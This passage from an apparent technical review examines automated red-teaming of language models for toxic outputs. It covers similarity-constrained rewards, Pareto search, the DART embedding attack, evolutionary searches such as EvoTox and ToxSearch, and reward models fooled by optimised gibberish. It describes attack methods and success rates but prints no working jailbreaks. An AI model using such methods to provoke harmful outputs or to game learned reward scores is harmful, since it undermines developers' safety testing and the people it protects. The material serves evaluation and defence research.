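Automatic adjustment can bring back the problem with averages. Suppose the reward is T + μ × (S − 0.70) and the tester adjusts μ until the average similarity is 0.70. Prompts above the floor now get a higher reward, so this is a weighted sum again, with μ in place of λ. The weight settles near 1.28, where B and D score the same, and the attacker uses a mixture of the two. To apply the floor to each prompt, the tester has to calculate every prompt's shortfall separately, so that B's surplus cannot offset D's shortfall.

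The KL penalty, which *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes as common practice, has the same limitation as the weighted sum. It penalizes any movement away from the starting model, however small, and does not limit how far a single prompt may go.

### Searching for the whole trade-off curve

All the rules so far make the tester choose a weight, a floor or a scale before seeing what the attacker can find. The alternative is to keep every prompt that no other prompt dominates. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on both terms and better on at least one. A sixth prompt with T = 0.25 and S = 0.80 would drop out because B scores higher on both terms, while A to E would all stay.

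The tester can then see how much similarity each step loses for the toxicity it gains. Going from C to D lowers similarity by 0.31 and raises toxicity by 0.42. Going from D to E lowers similarity by 0.35 but raises toxicity by only 0.07, which few people would want. The curve also contains the same prompts whether the tester uses raw or rescaled BERTScores, and whether they use probabilities or logits, because dominance depends only on which score is higher.

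*Pareto Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces ParetoPrompt, a method of this kind for writing better prompts in general, not for attacks. A language model writes two prompts for the same task, another model carries them out, and the method compares the scores. If one prompt dominates, training makes it more likely relative to the other. If neither does, training only stops the model from strongly preferring one, so that it keeps writing prompts with different trade-offs.

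In their most relevant experiment, the prompts had to make GPT-2 XL turn negative restaurant reviews into positive ones while preserving the content. Making a review positive conflicts with preserving its content, much as toxicity conflicts with similarity, although similarity here is between the original and rewritten reviews. Prompt fluency was a third score. Each method produced 64 prompts, and the results are averages over three runs.

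| Method | Non-dominated prompts | Best content score | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 14.7 | 46.7 | 572 |
| Product of the scores | 6.6 | 44.7 | 725 |
| Reward for added hypervolume | 13.2 | 52.6 | 1,429 |
| Evolutionary search using dominance | 11.6 | 77.5 | 1,838 |
| ParetoPrompt, best version | 34.8 | 82.9 | 2,406 |

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores the prompts cover. With two scores, it is the area of all combinations that at least one prompt matches or beats. For A to E, measured from a score of 0 on both terms, the area is 0.61. Removing C would reduce it to 0.56, while removing E would reduce it by less than 0.01. A search that rewards hypervolume would therefore reward C, which no weighted sum can select. Zhao and colleagues object that hypervolume has its own biases, because it depends on the point it is measured from and favours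 the parts of the curve that add the most area.

The table is weaker evidence against the weighted sum than it seems. Zhao and colleagues used a plain sum with one fixed set of weights, which is only supposed to find one kind of trade-off. A fairer test would run the sum with several sets of weights and divide the same number of queries among them. It would still miss prompts like C, but it would probably cover much more of the curve.

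Dominance also protects only against changes of scale, so a measure that puts prompts in the wrong order will still produce the wrong curve. If BERTScore rates a reversed question above a faithful paraphrase, for example, the reversed question can displace the paraphrase from the curve. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained on one measure of fluency, perplexity, and tested on another, a score for grammar. On Yelp reviews, the hypervolume of ParetoPrompt's best version fell only from 40.6 to 39.8, while that of the plain sum fell from 35.5 to 21.9. On a second dataset, MR, both fell sharply, ParetoPrompt's from 83.0 to 68.3 and the plain sum's from 76.5 to 54.4.

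Random variation in the outputs can do similar damage. A prompt with S = 0.95 might have an expected toxicity of 0.20. If the search scores it on one unusually toxic answer, with T = 0.90, the prompt appears to dominate B, C and D, and the search may discard all three. In the review experiment, Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging over 128 outputs for each prompt, but this required about 10 million outputs per training run. That is feasible with a small model run locally, but hardly with a commercial chatbot.

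Learning from dominance also becomes slow when most prompts are already good trade-offs. Prompts A to E form ten pairs, and none contains a dominant prompt, so ParetoPrompt would not learn from them which prompts to prefer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the problem gets worse as the number of scores grows. For example, a tester who adds fluency and diversity to toxicity and similarity would find fewer prompts that score worse than another prompt on all four.

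The ends of the curve are rarely useful. A is an exact copy of the reference prompt and has the highest possible similarity, so it stays on the curve unless another prompt matches its similarity and draws a more toxic answer. The prompt that draws the most toxic answer also stays, however unrelated it is. A tester can avoid using queries on unrelated prompts by first setting a low similarity floor and tracing the curve only above it. In the example, a floor of 0.40 would remove E and leave A, B, C and D to choose from.

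## How a similarity requirement changes the prompts that are found

If a tester raises the similarity floor from 0.70 to 0.90, every prompt that passes the new floor would also have passed the old one. The attacker loses options and gains none, so the highest toxicity it could possibly reach may stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise:

highest T among prompts with S ≥ 0.90 ≤ highest T among prompts with S ≥ 0.70

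Giving similarity more weight has much the same effect in the other forms of joint reward. In a weighted sum, for instance, a larger λ can only lower the toxicity of the best-scoring prompt or leave it unchanged.

With no floor on similarity, the prompt that draws the most toxic answer is the same for every reference prompt. With a floor of 1, almost no prompt is allowed except the reference prompt itself. Because the reference prompt passes every floor, the best allowed prompt always draws an answer at least as toxic as the reference prompt does. If an attacker's prompts draw less toxic answers than the reference prompts, the cause is a poor search rather than the floor.

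How fast the highest toxicity falls depends on the target model. Here are invented figures for two models and one reference prompt:

| Floor | None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest T for model X | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Highest T for model Y | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Models X and Y would score equally under a perfect search with no minimum similarity, even though X fails on prompts almost identical to an ordinary one and Y fails only on prompts that are quite different from it.

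### What the attacker can still change

A search with no similarity requirement can easily raise toxicity by changing the subject to something more provocative or by putting toxic words in the prompt for the target model to repeat. Once one of these methods works, the search may settle on a single prompt, as *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) notes of attackers that only maximise expected toxicity.

A high floor rules out a change of subject. It is less effective against toxic words, because one rude word in a long prompt barely lowers the similarity, but it does stop the attacker from adding a whole paragraph of them. Otherwise the attacker has to find small changes to which the target model happens to be sensitive, such as a synonym, a different word order or a misspelling. (A reward for likely prompts, like ASTPrompter's, restricts the search in another way and doesn't tie it to a reference prompt.)

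Unlike a free search, which finds a prompt that the model handles badly, a constrained search finds two nearly identical prompts that the model handles very differently. A developer can then see which change made the difference.

### When the search misses the best prompt

The shrinking-set argument is about the best prompt that exists, but an attacker can only report the best one it finds. Suppose the most toxic prompt overall has T = 0.95, and the most toxic one with S ≥ 0.90 has T = 0.60. With 50 tries and no similarity requirement, an attacker might reach only T = 0.40, because it spreads its tries over an enormous set. With the requirement, it might reach T = 0.55, because there are far fewer small edits to try, and the stricter search would look more successful.

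In practice, searches do miss high-scoring prompts. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares the original ToxSearch with a version that develops several groups of prompts in parallel. Both ran for 50 generations against Llama 3.1 8B. The best toxicity score was about 0.73 with separate groups and 0.47 without, though 95% of the prompts scored below roughly 0.3 in both versions. Part of the gap may be luck, because each version ran only five times and the original had found a prompt that scored 0.60 in an earlier set of ten runs.

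Corbo and colleagues found something similar by deliberately making EvoTox's reward less accurate. In one variant, they halved every toxicity score above 0.35, about where the search usually stalled, to push the search towards other prompts. This variant beat the best score of the same search with unaltered rewards in 63% of cases, although typical scores did not differ significantly.

A difference between the results of an unconstrained and a constrained search can come from the constraint or from the optimiser. The clearest comparison uses the same attacker and changes only how much its prompts may differ from the originals.

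### DART

Nöther and colleagues ran such a comparison with an attacker they call DART (Diffusion for Auditing and Red-Teaming). The objective is to maximise

the average toxicity score of the responses, subject to distance(reference prompt, altered prompt) ≤ ε for every reference prompt

The budget ε is the maximum distance allowed between an altered prompt and its reference prompt. A larger ε allows larger changes, so raising it has the opposite effect to raising a similarity floor.

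Most attackers write an altered prompt one token at a time and have to rebuild the whole sentence to change a small part of it. DART makes its changes to the prompt's embedding instead:

1. An encoder turns the reference prompt into a vector that represents the whole text.
2. A small neural network reads the prompt and the vector, and proposes a shift, which is another vector of the same length.
3. DART subtracts the shift from the original vector.
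4. A program called vec2text turns the result back into text. It guesses a text, computes its embedding, and corrects the guess to bring it closer to the vector it was given.
5. The target model answers this text, and a toxicity classifier scores the interaction.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network. During training, DART adds random variation to each shift so that it tries different directions. During testing, it uses the network's proposed shift unchanged.

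The training loss enforces the budget with the penalty

β × max(0, size of the proposed shift − ε)

With ε = 0.5, a shift of 0.4 incurs no penalty and a shift of 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.1β. The penalty applies to each prompt separately, but it is soft, so the attacker can exceed ε if the answer is toxic enough.

The penalty also applies to the shift, not to the finished text, and vec2text may not reconstruct the shifted vector exactly. If the embeddings have length 1, as those of many encoders do, a shift of 0.1 leaves a cosine of at least 0.995 with the original. But the altered prompts found with ε = 0.1 had average cosines of only 0.86 to 0.92. The conversion back to text probably added further changes, though the shifts may instead have exceeded 0.1. If the embeddings have length 1, ε = 2 restricts almost nothing, because a shift of that size can turn a vector in any direction.

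### The experiment

Nöther and colleagues used two sets of reference prompts. One came from conversations in which people had tried to provoke an AI assistant, so many of its prompts were already offensive. The other was Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions written by GPT-4. They took only the first message of each conversation and left out prompts longer than 32 tokens.

The target models were Vicuna-7b, Llama-2-7b-chat, and a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions. Llama-2-7b-chat had the most safety training. All three models are small and date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates below may be far from those for current models.

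DART had five baselines. The first was the unmodified reference prompts. The second was a paraphrasing model of about DART's size, which the researchers trained using reinforcement learning with a minimum similarity requirement. The other three used an uncensored version of Llama 2 to rewrite the prompts without further training. The zero-shot baseline used only a request for a rewrite, the few-shot baseline added some earlier successes as examples, and FLIRT replaced those examples with better ones as it found them.

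The table shows attack success rates in percent at a toxicity threshold of 50%. The first number in each cell is for the provocative prompts and the second is for Alpaca.

| Method | GPT-2 | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified prompts | 2.27 / 0.00 | 1.58 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.12 |
| Reinforcement learning, floor 0.9 | 1.88 / 0.05 | 1.37 / 0.44 | 0.05 / 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning, floor 0.5 | 1.29 / 0.15 | 1.07 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.15 |
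| Reinforcement learning, floor 0.25 | 0.59 / 0.22 | 0.85 / 0.37 | 0.07 / 0.15 |
| Zero-shot | 1.83 / 0.01 | 1.71 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.02 |
| Few-shot | 1.71 / 1.56 | 1.98 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.34 |
| FLIRT | 3.20 / 0.12 | 0.73 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.17 |
| DART, ε = 0.1 | 3.81 / 0.22 | 2.49 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.15 |
| DART, ε = 0.5 | 15.38 / 8.03 | 3.88 / 3.10 | 1.07 / 0.46 |
| DART, ε = 2 | 42.02 / 34.9 | 43.2 / 45.1 | 3.39 / 3.86 |

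DART's success rate rises with the budget in every column, as the shrinking-set argument implies for a good optimiser, but the size of the increase varies a lot. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 quadruples the success rate for provocative prompts on GPT-2 but adds little on Vicuna, where most of the gain comes between 0.5 and 2. Vicuna therefore seems to have had fewer failures close to the reference prompts than GPT-2, even though both models failed about equally often when the budget was large.

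The reference prompts also matter less as the budget grows, which makes sense because the attacker can move further from them. On GPT-2 with ε = 0.1, DART succeeds 17 times as often from provocative prompts as from Alpaca's ordinary ones. With ε = 0.5 it succeeds about twice as often, and with ε = 2 the two rates are close. On Vicuna and Llama 2 with ε = 2, it succeeds slightly more often from Alpaca's prompts.

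A fair comparison between DART and a baseline requires prompts that are about equally similar to the originals. On the provocative prompts, zero-shot rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the originals, slightly lower than DART's 0.73 or 0.74 with ε = 0.5. DART succeeded about eight times as often as zero-shot rewriting on GPT-2 and twice as often on Vicuna, but only slightly more often on Llama 2 (1.07% versus 0.83%). On Alpaca prompts with the tightest budget, DART did slightly worse on Llama 2 than reinforcement learning with a similarity floor of 0.9, but both rates are so low that they reflect only a handful of successful prompts.

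Low success rates on Llama 2 are hard to interpret. Nöther and colleagues point out that many reference prompts probably have no harmful version nearby, so nobody knows the highest possible success rate. DART's 1.07% could be close to that maximum or far below it.

### The baseline that did worse with more freedom

The reinforcement-learning baseline used this reward:

−10 if the cosine is below the floor, and the classifier's logit otherwise

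On GPT-2 with provocative prompts, the attack lowered the success rate from 2.27% for the unmodified prompts to 1.88% with a minimum similarity of 0.9. Lowering the minimum reduced the rate further, to 1.29% and then 0.59%. A perfect optimiser would have shown the opposite pattern, since a lower minimum only adds prompts to choose from.

The percentages fit a test set of about 4,100 prompts. If the set was that size, toxic answers first fell from 93 to 77, which could be chance, but the last percentage corresponds to only 24 toxic answers.

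The scale of the reward partly explains this. With a floor of 0.25, the average logit on GPT-2 was −7.42, up from −8.24 for the unmodified prompts, even though the success rate was lower. That is a rise in probability from about 0.03% to 0.06%. The attacker was making harmless answers look slightly less harmless, which increased its reward but produced no successes. FLIRT had the same problem on Vicuna, where its average logit was much higher than that of the unmodified prompts but its success rate was less than half of theirs.

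The penalty for falling below the similarity floor was also mild. A prompt that met the floor but drew a harmless answer typically scored between −8 and −9, and one below the floor scored only one or two points lower. With a floor of 0.25, the average cosine similarity on Vicuna was 0.23, so at least some prompts must have been below the floor.

Nöther and colleagues also trained this attacker without the penalty, using only a KL term to keep its language ordinary. The average cosine fell to 0.15, compared with a floor of 0.5 in the original version, while the average reward hardly changed, from −8.63 to −8.60. They conclude that the penalty is needed to keep prompts close and doesn't make them less effective. The first conclusion is well supported. The second reflects the weakness of this attacker more than the effect of requiring similarity, because the attacker found almost no effective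 prompts with or without the penalty. DART's results show that a better attacker gains a great deal when the similarity limit is looser.

Nöther and colleagues attribute the baseline's weakness to its having to rewrite each sentence from the beginning. This explanation is plausible, and DART's lead over the baseline was stable when they repeated both methods five times on Vicuna. But the methods also differ in other ways, including how each attacker explores, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

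### Lost intent and typing errors

For each method, Nöther and colleagues read up to 100 toxic responses and judged whether each was still related to the reference prompt. They call this "intent maintained". For the provocative prompts, the results with DART were:

| Budget | Average cosine (GPT-2, Vicuna, Llama 2) | Intent maintained (GPT-2, Vicuna, Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.87, 0.86, 0.89 | 92%, 98%, 100% |
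| ε = 0.5 | 0.73, 0.74, 0.73 | 83%, 82%, 84% |
| ε = 2 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.43 | 64%, 53%, 39% |

With the largest budget, a third to more than half of the successes were no longer related to the reference prompt. Even so, a larger budget produced more toxic answers that were still related to it. On GPT-2, multiplying the success rate by the share of successes that stayed related gives about 13% of prompts with ε = 0.5 and 27% with ε = 2.

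Relatedness to the reference prompt is a lenient test of whether an altered prompt keeps the original intent. If someone asks how to calm an angry customer and the model insults angry customers, the answer is related to the question, but the altered prompt may have asked for something else. The Alpaca figures are less reliable because they are identical for ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 on all three target models, which looks like a copying error. They therefore can't be used to tell how much intent was lost on ordinary prompts with the larger budget.

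Some of the printed examples also draw toxicity from the prompt's own words. One reference prompt was a request for a café's tag line. The altered version mentioned blood, and so did Vicuna's slogan. This example used ε = 0.5, so even a moderate budget let the attacker supply the unpleasant content itself. In other examples the altered prompt is no longer a question.

Most of DART's prompts contain small errors, such as typing mistakes, bad grammar, or unrelated words and characters. Its objective doesn't reward fluency, and the conversion from vectors back to text probably adds some of the errors. Nöther and colleagues argue that a model's safety should survive such errors, but concede that failures on correct sentences might be easier to interpret. Their argument is reasonable, since real users often make typing mistakes. But if a prompt has a changed verb, two misspellings and a stray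 word, a developer can't tell which of them caused the toxic answer. The errors also weaken any claim that the prompts are stealthy for human readers, who may notice a stray word even when the cosine similarity is high.

### Differences by topic

Nöther and colleagues tested Vicuna topic by topic, using ε = 0.5 and BeaverTails, a collection of prompts labelled by type of harm. DART succeeded much more often on controversial and adult topics, where the altered prompts drew slurs, insults and sexually explicit text. Its success rate was low for violence, privacy, and illegal or dangerous instructions, except for questions about non-violent unethical behaviour.

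They take this to show where Vicuna's safety training was weak, but it may partly reflect what a toxicity classifier can detect. A polite answer that reveals someone's home address would give the attacker almost no reward, so the low success rate for privacy is weak evidence that Vicuna protected private information. A developer would need a classifier for privacy violations to test whether it did.

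### Searches with no reward for similarity

EvoTox and ToxSearch also make many small changes, but their rewards measure only toxicity. EvoTox produces five rewordings of each parent prompt, each aimed at a different kind of toxic answer, such as insulting or sexist ones. A rewording meant to draw out insults may well contain insults itself, and the search doesn't check how far the prompt has drifted from the original.

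Corbo and colleagues gave EvoTox 50 tests per session, and it clearly outperformed an equal number of harmful questions drawn at random from a dataset. Two groups of 15 psychologists and psychotherapists then rated a sample of the responses from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Responses to the original questions averaged 1.6, and responses to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5. Their ratings are a useful check because the raters played no part in the reward, so the search couldn't have exploited flaws in their judgment. It is unknown how much of each original question survived in the evolved prompts.

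ToxSearch's edits range from replacing one word to rewriting the prompt to resemble the ten most successful prompts so far. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten runs against Llama 3.1 8B. "Top tier" is the share of new prompts that scored close to the best found so far. A rewrite counts as unusable if the rewriting model refused, ignored its instructions or didn't produce a question.

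| Edit | Top tier | Unusable | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 6.3% | 4.8% | −0.06 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 5.9% | 12.6% | −0.06 |
| Hide a word and have the model fill the gap | 5.6% | 28.0% | −0.06 |
| Negate the prompt | 4.5% | 18.4% | −0.07 |
| Translate into Hindi and back | 4.4% | 20.1% | −0.08 |
| Paraphrase | 3.0% | 40.2% | −0.07 |
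| Add typing errors | 3.0% | 53.6% | −0.07 |
| Rewrite using the ten best prompts | 8.3% | 44.0% | −0.18 |

Shelar and Desell conclude that small word substitutions give the best balance between yield and variance. The claim about yield is reasonable if unusable rewrites count against an edit. The evidence on variance is weak, because the standard deviation of toxicity changes was 0.12 for the word substitutions and between 0.09 and 0.13 for the other edits. Only one of the 66 pairs of edits differed significantly in top-tier rate after correction for multiple comparisons.

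Many of the clear differences come from the rewriting model, not the target. Typing errors look like one of the worst edits because more than half of the attempts were unusable. Among valid, non-duplicate new prompts, 6.4% reached the top tier, close to the 7.0% for synonyms. So these results don't contradict DART's, where many successful prompts contained typing errors.

The average change is negative for every edit, which seems odd for a search that raises toxicity over time. But the search picks many of its parents for their high scores, and each score comes from a single response. Some parents were simply lucky, so even an exact copy would tend to score lower the next time. The search makes progress through the few edits that do much better than average. (The −0.18 for the last edit isn't comparable with the others, because Shelar and Desell measured it against the highest-scoring of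 the ten example prompts.)

A small edit can change a prompt's meaning completely, so these results don't show that staying close to the original prompt is a good strategy. Two of the edits in the table are designed to reverse the meaning. In one published example, a negation turns a question about how to avoid being manipulated in a business deal into one about how to manipulate others. The example for paraphrasing changes the question in much the same way. Both edited questions might well pass a similarity floor based on BERTScore.

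### Why the results are hard to compare

Comparing DART's success rates with the results of EvoTox and ToxSearch cannot show how much a similarity requirement reduces an attack's success, because the experiments differ in too many other ways.

| | DART | EvoTox | ToxSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on distance from the original | Soft budget | None | None |
| Starting prompts | Provocative or ordinary | Harmful questions | Harmful questions |
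| Target model's answers | Always the likeliest next word | Random sampling | Random sampling |
| Main result | Share of prompts that succeed | Best score per session | Scores of the best prompts |

DART trains once and then gets one attempt at each test prompt. EvoTox gets 50 attempts at a single question and reports the best, which would raise its scores even if its edits were useless. EvoTox and ToxSearch use Perspective as the classifier and DART uses a different one, so a score of 0.5 from DART isn't equivalent to a 0.5 from the other two. The three also attack different models, and EvoTox's targets include the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

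A direct test could run EvoTox with and without a minimum similarity requirement, using the same questions and number of queries, and then score the winning prompts again on new responses. If the constrained version scored nearly as high as the unconstrained one, that would suggest that most of the failures are near the original questions. Until someone runs such a test, DART's results at three budgets are better evidence of how much a similarity requirement weakens an attack, even though the target models are old.

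### Do the prompts work on other models?

Shelar and Desell collected 437 of the best prompts from their searches on Llama 3.1 8B and tried each of them once on six other models.

| Model | Average toxicity | Refused or invalid responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in the search) | 0.342 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 25.6% |
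| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 43.9% |

The average fell by 30% to 54%, though a few prompts still scored above 0.5 on at least one model. Qwen and Mistral gave the most toxic answers, and Llama 3.2 3B gave the least toxic. These results don't support Shelar and Desell's statement, in their introduction and conclusion, that the prompts transferred best within the Llama family. The two Llama 3.2 models also refused far more often than the rest, so their safety training probably mattered more than their relation to the original target.

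The real loss in transfer may be smaller than these figures. The search selected the 437 prompts for high scores on single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and where a prompt appeared more than once, Shelar and Desell kept its highest score. If a prompt usually draws an answer with T = 0.20 but once drew one with T = 0.35 during the search, its recorded score is 0.35. An identical second model would usually score 0.20, so the transfer would look poor. Running the prompts again on Llama 3.1 8B would show how much of the drop comes from selecting high scores.

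Prompts found with a high similarity floor might transfer to other models less well than prompts found with a low one. Changing the subject to something provocative could affect many models, while a misspelling that triggers a toxic response from one model may have no effect on another. But models trained on similar data may share some weaknesses. Nöther and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each target model and did not report trying one model's prompts on another, so their experiment doesn't show how well either kind of prompt transfers.

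## Checking the results and using them to make models safer

A high joint reward does not by itself prove that the target model has a weakness. The model may rarely give that toxic answer, the classifier may have misjudged it, or the altered prompt may ask for something different from the reference prompt. The reference prompt may also draw toxic answers just as often, in which case the attacker's changes had no effect.

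### Sampling the reference prompt as often as the altered ones

Suppose an attacker writes 60 altered versions of "What should I say to a colleague who is always late?" and collects one answer to each. The best version has S = 0.96 and its answer has T = 0.81, while the only answer to the reference prompt has T = 0.04. The search seems to have found a tiny change that makes the model give abusive answers.

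Now suppose that the target model gives a toxic answer about 3% of the time to all these prompts, including the reference prompt. The chance of at least one toxic answer in 60 is 84%, so the attacker would probably have reported a success even if none of its changes had any effect. More sampling reveals this:

| Comparison | Reference prompt | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | T = 0.04 (one answer) | T = 0.81 (best of 60 answers) |
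| Highest T in 60 answers | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Toxic answers in 200 new ones | 7 | 6 (best version only) |

The apparent gain of 0.77 came from comparing the best of 60 answers with a single answer. The last row rules out a large effect but not a small one. The tester would need about 750 answers to each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level.

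### Other classifiers and human readers

The tester should then score the new answers with a classifier that the search did not use. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers on their own, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was both the target model and the judge that supplied the rewards, so they needed a separate classifier to calculate attack success rates. They used one made for the benchmark HarmBench.

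Yun and colleagues used the same version of Llama Guard for the reward and for the final results. They also ran a search with a different classifier, HarmAug-Guard, as the reward. This tests whether the method works with another reward, but not whether the two classifiers agree about the same answers. The toxicity rate in that experiment (87.35%, standard deviation 0.15) is identical to the rate in a different experiment in the paper, which may be a copying error.

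Human readers should check whether the altered prompt still asks for the same thing as the reference prompt, since similarity scores can miss a reversed request. They should compare the two prompts before seeing the answers, because a shocking answer might influence their judgment. They also need a stricter question than the one in the DART experiment, which was whether the response was still related to the reference prompt. They could ask whether a good answer to one prompt would also be a good answer to the other.

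Human reading takes the most effort, so it makes sense to do it last. Suppose a search finds 200 apparent successes. After repeated sampling, 90 remain, another classifier confirms 70 of those, and readers find that 45 of the 70 kept their meaning. The tester should report all four numbers, because the drops between them show whether the search mostly benefited from lucky samples or exploited flaws in the classifier or the similarity score.

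### Failed scores and wrongly credited successes

Sometimes the target model returns nothing, or the judge replies in a form that the program can't read. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) explain how they handle such failures when testing the safeguards around language models in financial services. A judge gives each response a compliance score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.25 counts as a successful attack. If the response is empty or the score is unreadable, they set the score to 1, or full compliance, so that a technical failure can't count as a success. They leave these attempts out of the attacker's training and track them separately.

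Leaving out crashed attempts matters because the attacker learns by comparing each prompt's reward with the average for prompts written for the same goal. Suppose two prompts earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and a third gets 0 because the software crashed. The average is 0.33, so training would encourage the prompt that earned 0.4. Without the crashed attempt, the average is 0.5, and training would discourage that prompt.

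Published success rates also depend on whether crashed attempts are counted. If 8 of 100 attempts succeed and 20 crash, the success rate is 8% of all attempts or 10% of those that didn't crash. A report should give the number of attempts, successes and crashes.

A judge can also count an attack as successful when the model really does fail, but not in the way intended. In the paper's example, an attack meant to obtain a recipe for chocolate cake makes the model give out someone's email address and phone number instead. A similarity search has the same problem when altering the prompt changes the question and the model gives a toxic answer to the new one.

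Liu and colleagues collected 274 responses that their judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had counted as successes even though its explanations suggested the attack might have missed its goal. One of the researchers read all 274 and found that none had achieved the goal. They picked suspicious cases, so this result doesn't show how often the judge is wrong overall. Nobody else checked the researcher's verdicts.

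Another model, TypeSafe Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes (81.4%). But Jev also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited in a much larger set of recorded exchanges. Opus was presumably wrong about some of those, so it is unclear how many real successes Jev would reject. A check with another model therefore seems useful but can't replace human reading.

High agreement between two models can also be misleading. After training on Opus's labels, a small model called Laya agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time, up from 52.7%. Laya may have learned Opus's mistakes along with its correct verdicts, so it would make a poor independent check.

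### Meaningless text with excellent scores

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) shows how badly a learned score can fail under optimisation. Zhang, Huo and colleagues attacked reward models, which developers use to score the quality of answers when training chatbots. A language model wrote answers, and a fixed substitution replaced their tokens with others, turning them into gibberish. The reward model scored the gibberish, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to raise that score.

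They decoded the attacker's token numbers with another model's vocabulary in one substitution and shuffled the vocabulary at random in the other. They compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. The percentages show how often a text scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
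| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Optimised gibberish, another model's vocabulary | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

The Llama-based reward model had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It gave random tokens low scores, so it doesn't reward all nonsense. Before the attacker's training, text with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 and beat GPT-5's answers only about 1% of the time. The search reliably found high-scoring gibberish that ordinary testing would probably never have found.

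The length of the texts also affected the scores. In the attack that used another model's vocabulary, the Llama-based model gave the full texts an average score of more than 30. With the last eighth cut off, the average fell to about 7, well below GPT-5's, so a tester who checked only shortened texts would have missed the problem.

Searches for toxic answers are less prone to this failure, because the classifier scores the target model's text, which the attacker can influence only through the prompt. A high similarity floor should also keep the prompt from turning into gibberish. Neither protection is complete, since the floor doesn't restrict the answer. But anyone who read a few of the texts that produced this failure would have seen that they were nonsense, so reading the highest-scoring answers is an easy precaution.

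### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them about which attack is stronger or which model is safer, because many comparisons are between unlike things or rely on measurements of low validity. They use inferential statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when a comparison is meaningful.

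For attacks with a joint reward, the rates must at least refer to the same similarity floor. Here are invented success rates for two attacks on the same target model:

| Similarity floor | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| Attack Q | 24% | 21% | 18% |

At the same similarity floor of 0.90, Q succeeds more than four times as often as P. P would look much stronger if one team reported only P's rate at 0.60 and another reported only Q's rate at 0.90. The full curves also show that P depends on moving far from the reference prompt, while most of Q's successes stay close enough to it to meet a strict floor. A developer who worries about ordinary users getting toxic answers by accident should care more about Q, but a single figure at 0.60 would lead them to focus on P.

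The tester should run a separate search at each floor. Running one search at 0.60 and discarding the prompts below 0.90 takes less compute, but it underestimates how well the attack works at 0.90. A floor of 0.60 gives the attacker no extra reward for prompts above 0.90, and the attacker might have found many more of them if the reward had required them.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts per prompt. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 63% of the reference prompts with 100 independent attempts at each.

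Real attempts are rarely independent, so a formula can't convert one rate into the other. In the gibberish experiment, for instance, Zhang and colleagues made eight attempts on each of 100 prompts. With the shuffled vocabulary, 92.9% of attempts succeeded against the Qwen-based reward model. All eight attempts failed on six prompts, and nearly every attempt on the other 94 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the eight would have succeeded on practically every prompt.

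Longer conversations also give an attacker more chances. The larger attacker trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench's goals with one message to GPT-4.1 and on 91.0% with up to five. Part of the gain may come from adapting to the model's replies, and part from having more attempts.

A fair comparison also has to count training queries, such as those DART makes before its single attempt at each test prompt. Yun and colleagues gave all the attackers they trained by reinforcement learning the same number of reward queries. A report on a similarity search could give both the number of queries used in training and the number used on each reference prompt.

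### Training models to refuse the prompts

Developers can use successful prompts to train the target model. In the 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues, six attack methods each produced 1,024 prompts. The researchers instructed the target model, Gemma-2b-it, to refuse these prompts, then trained a separate copy of it on each method's prompts and the resulting refusals. They tested every copy against the prompts from all six methods.

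Before this training, prompts from Lee and colleagues' own best method drew toxic responses 85% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 3.75% for the copy trained on prompts from that method and between 81% and 92% for the other five copies. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of their prompts. This is plausible for one of the other methods, whose prompts worked 98% of the time but were almost identical to one another. But the remaining four methods found far fewer prompts that worked. One found none, so its copy of the model learned to refuse prompts that had never drawn a toxic response.

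Yun and colleagues used a similar design with four target models, but their method, Active Attacks, also retrained the target model during the search. Without safety training, the models resisted 39.59% of the prompts on average. Training on prompts from Lee and colleagues' method raised this to 91.00%, and training on prompts from Active Attacks raised it to 99.71%.

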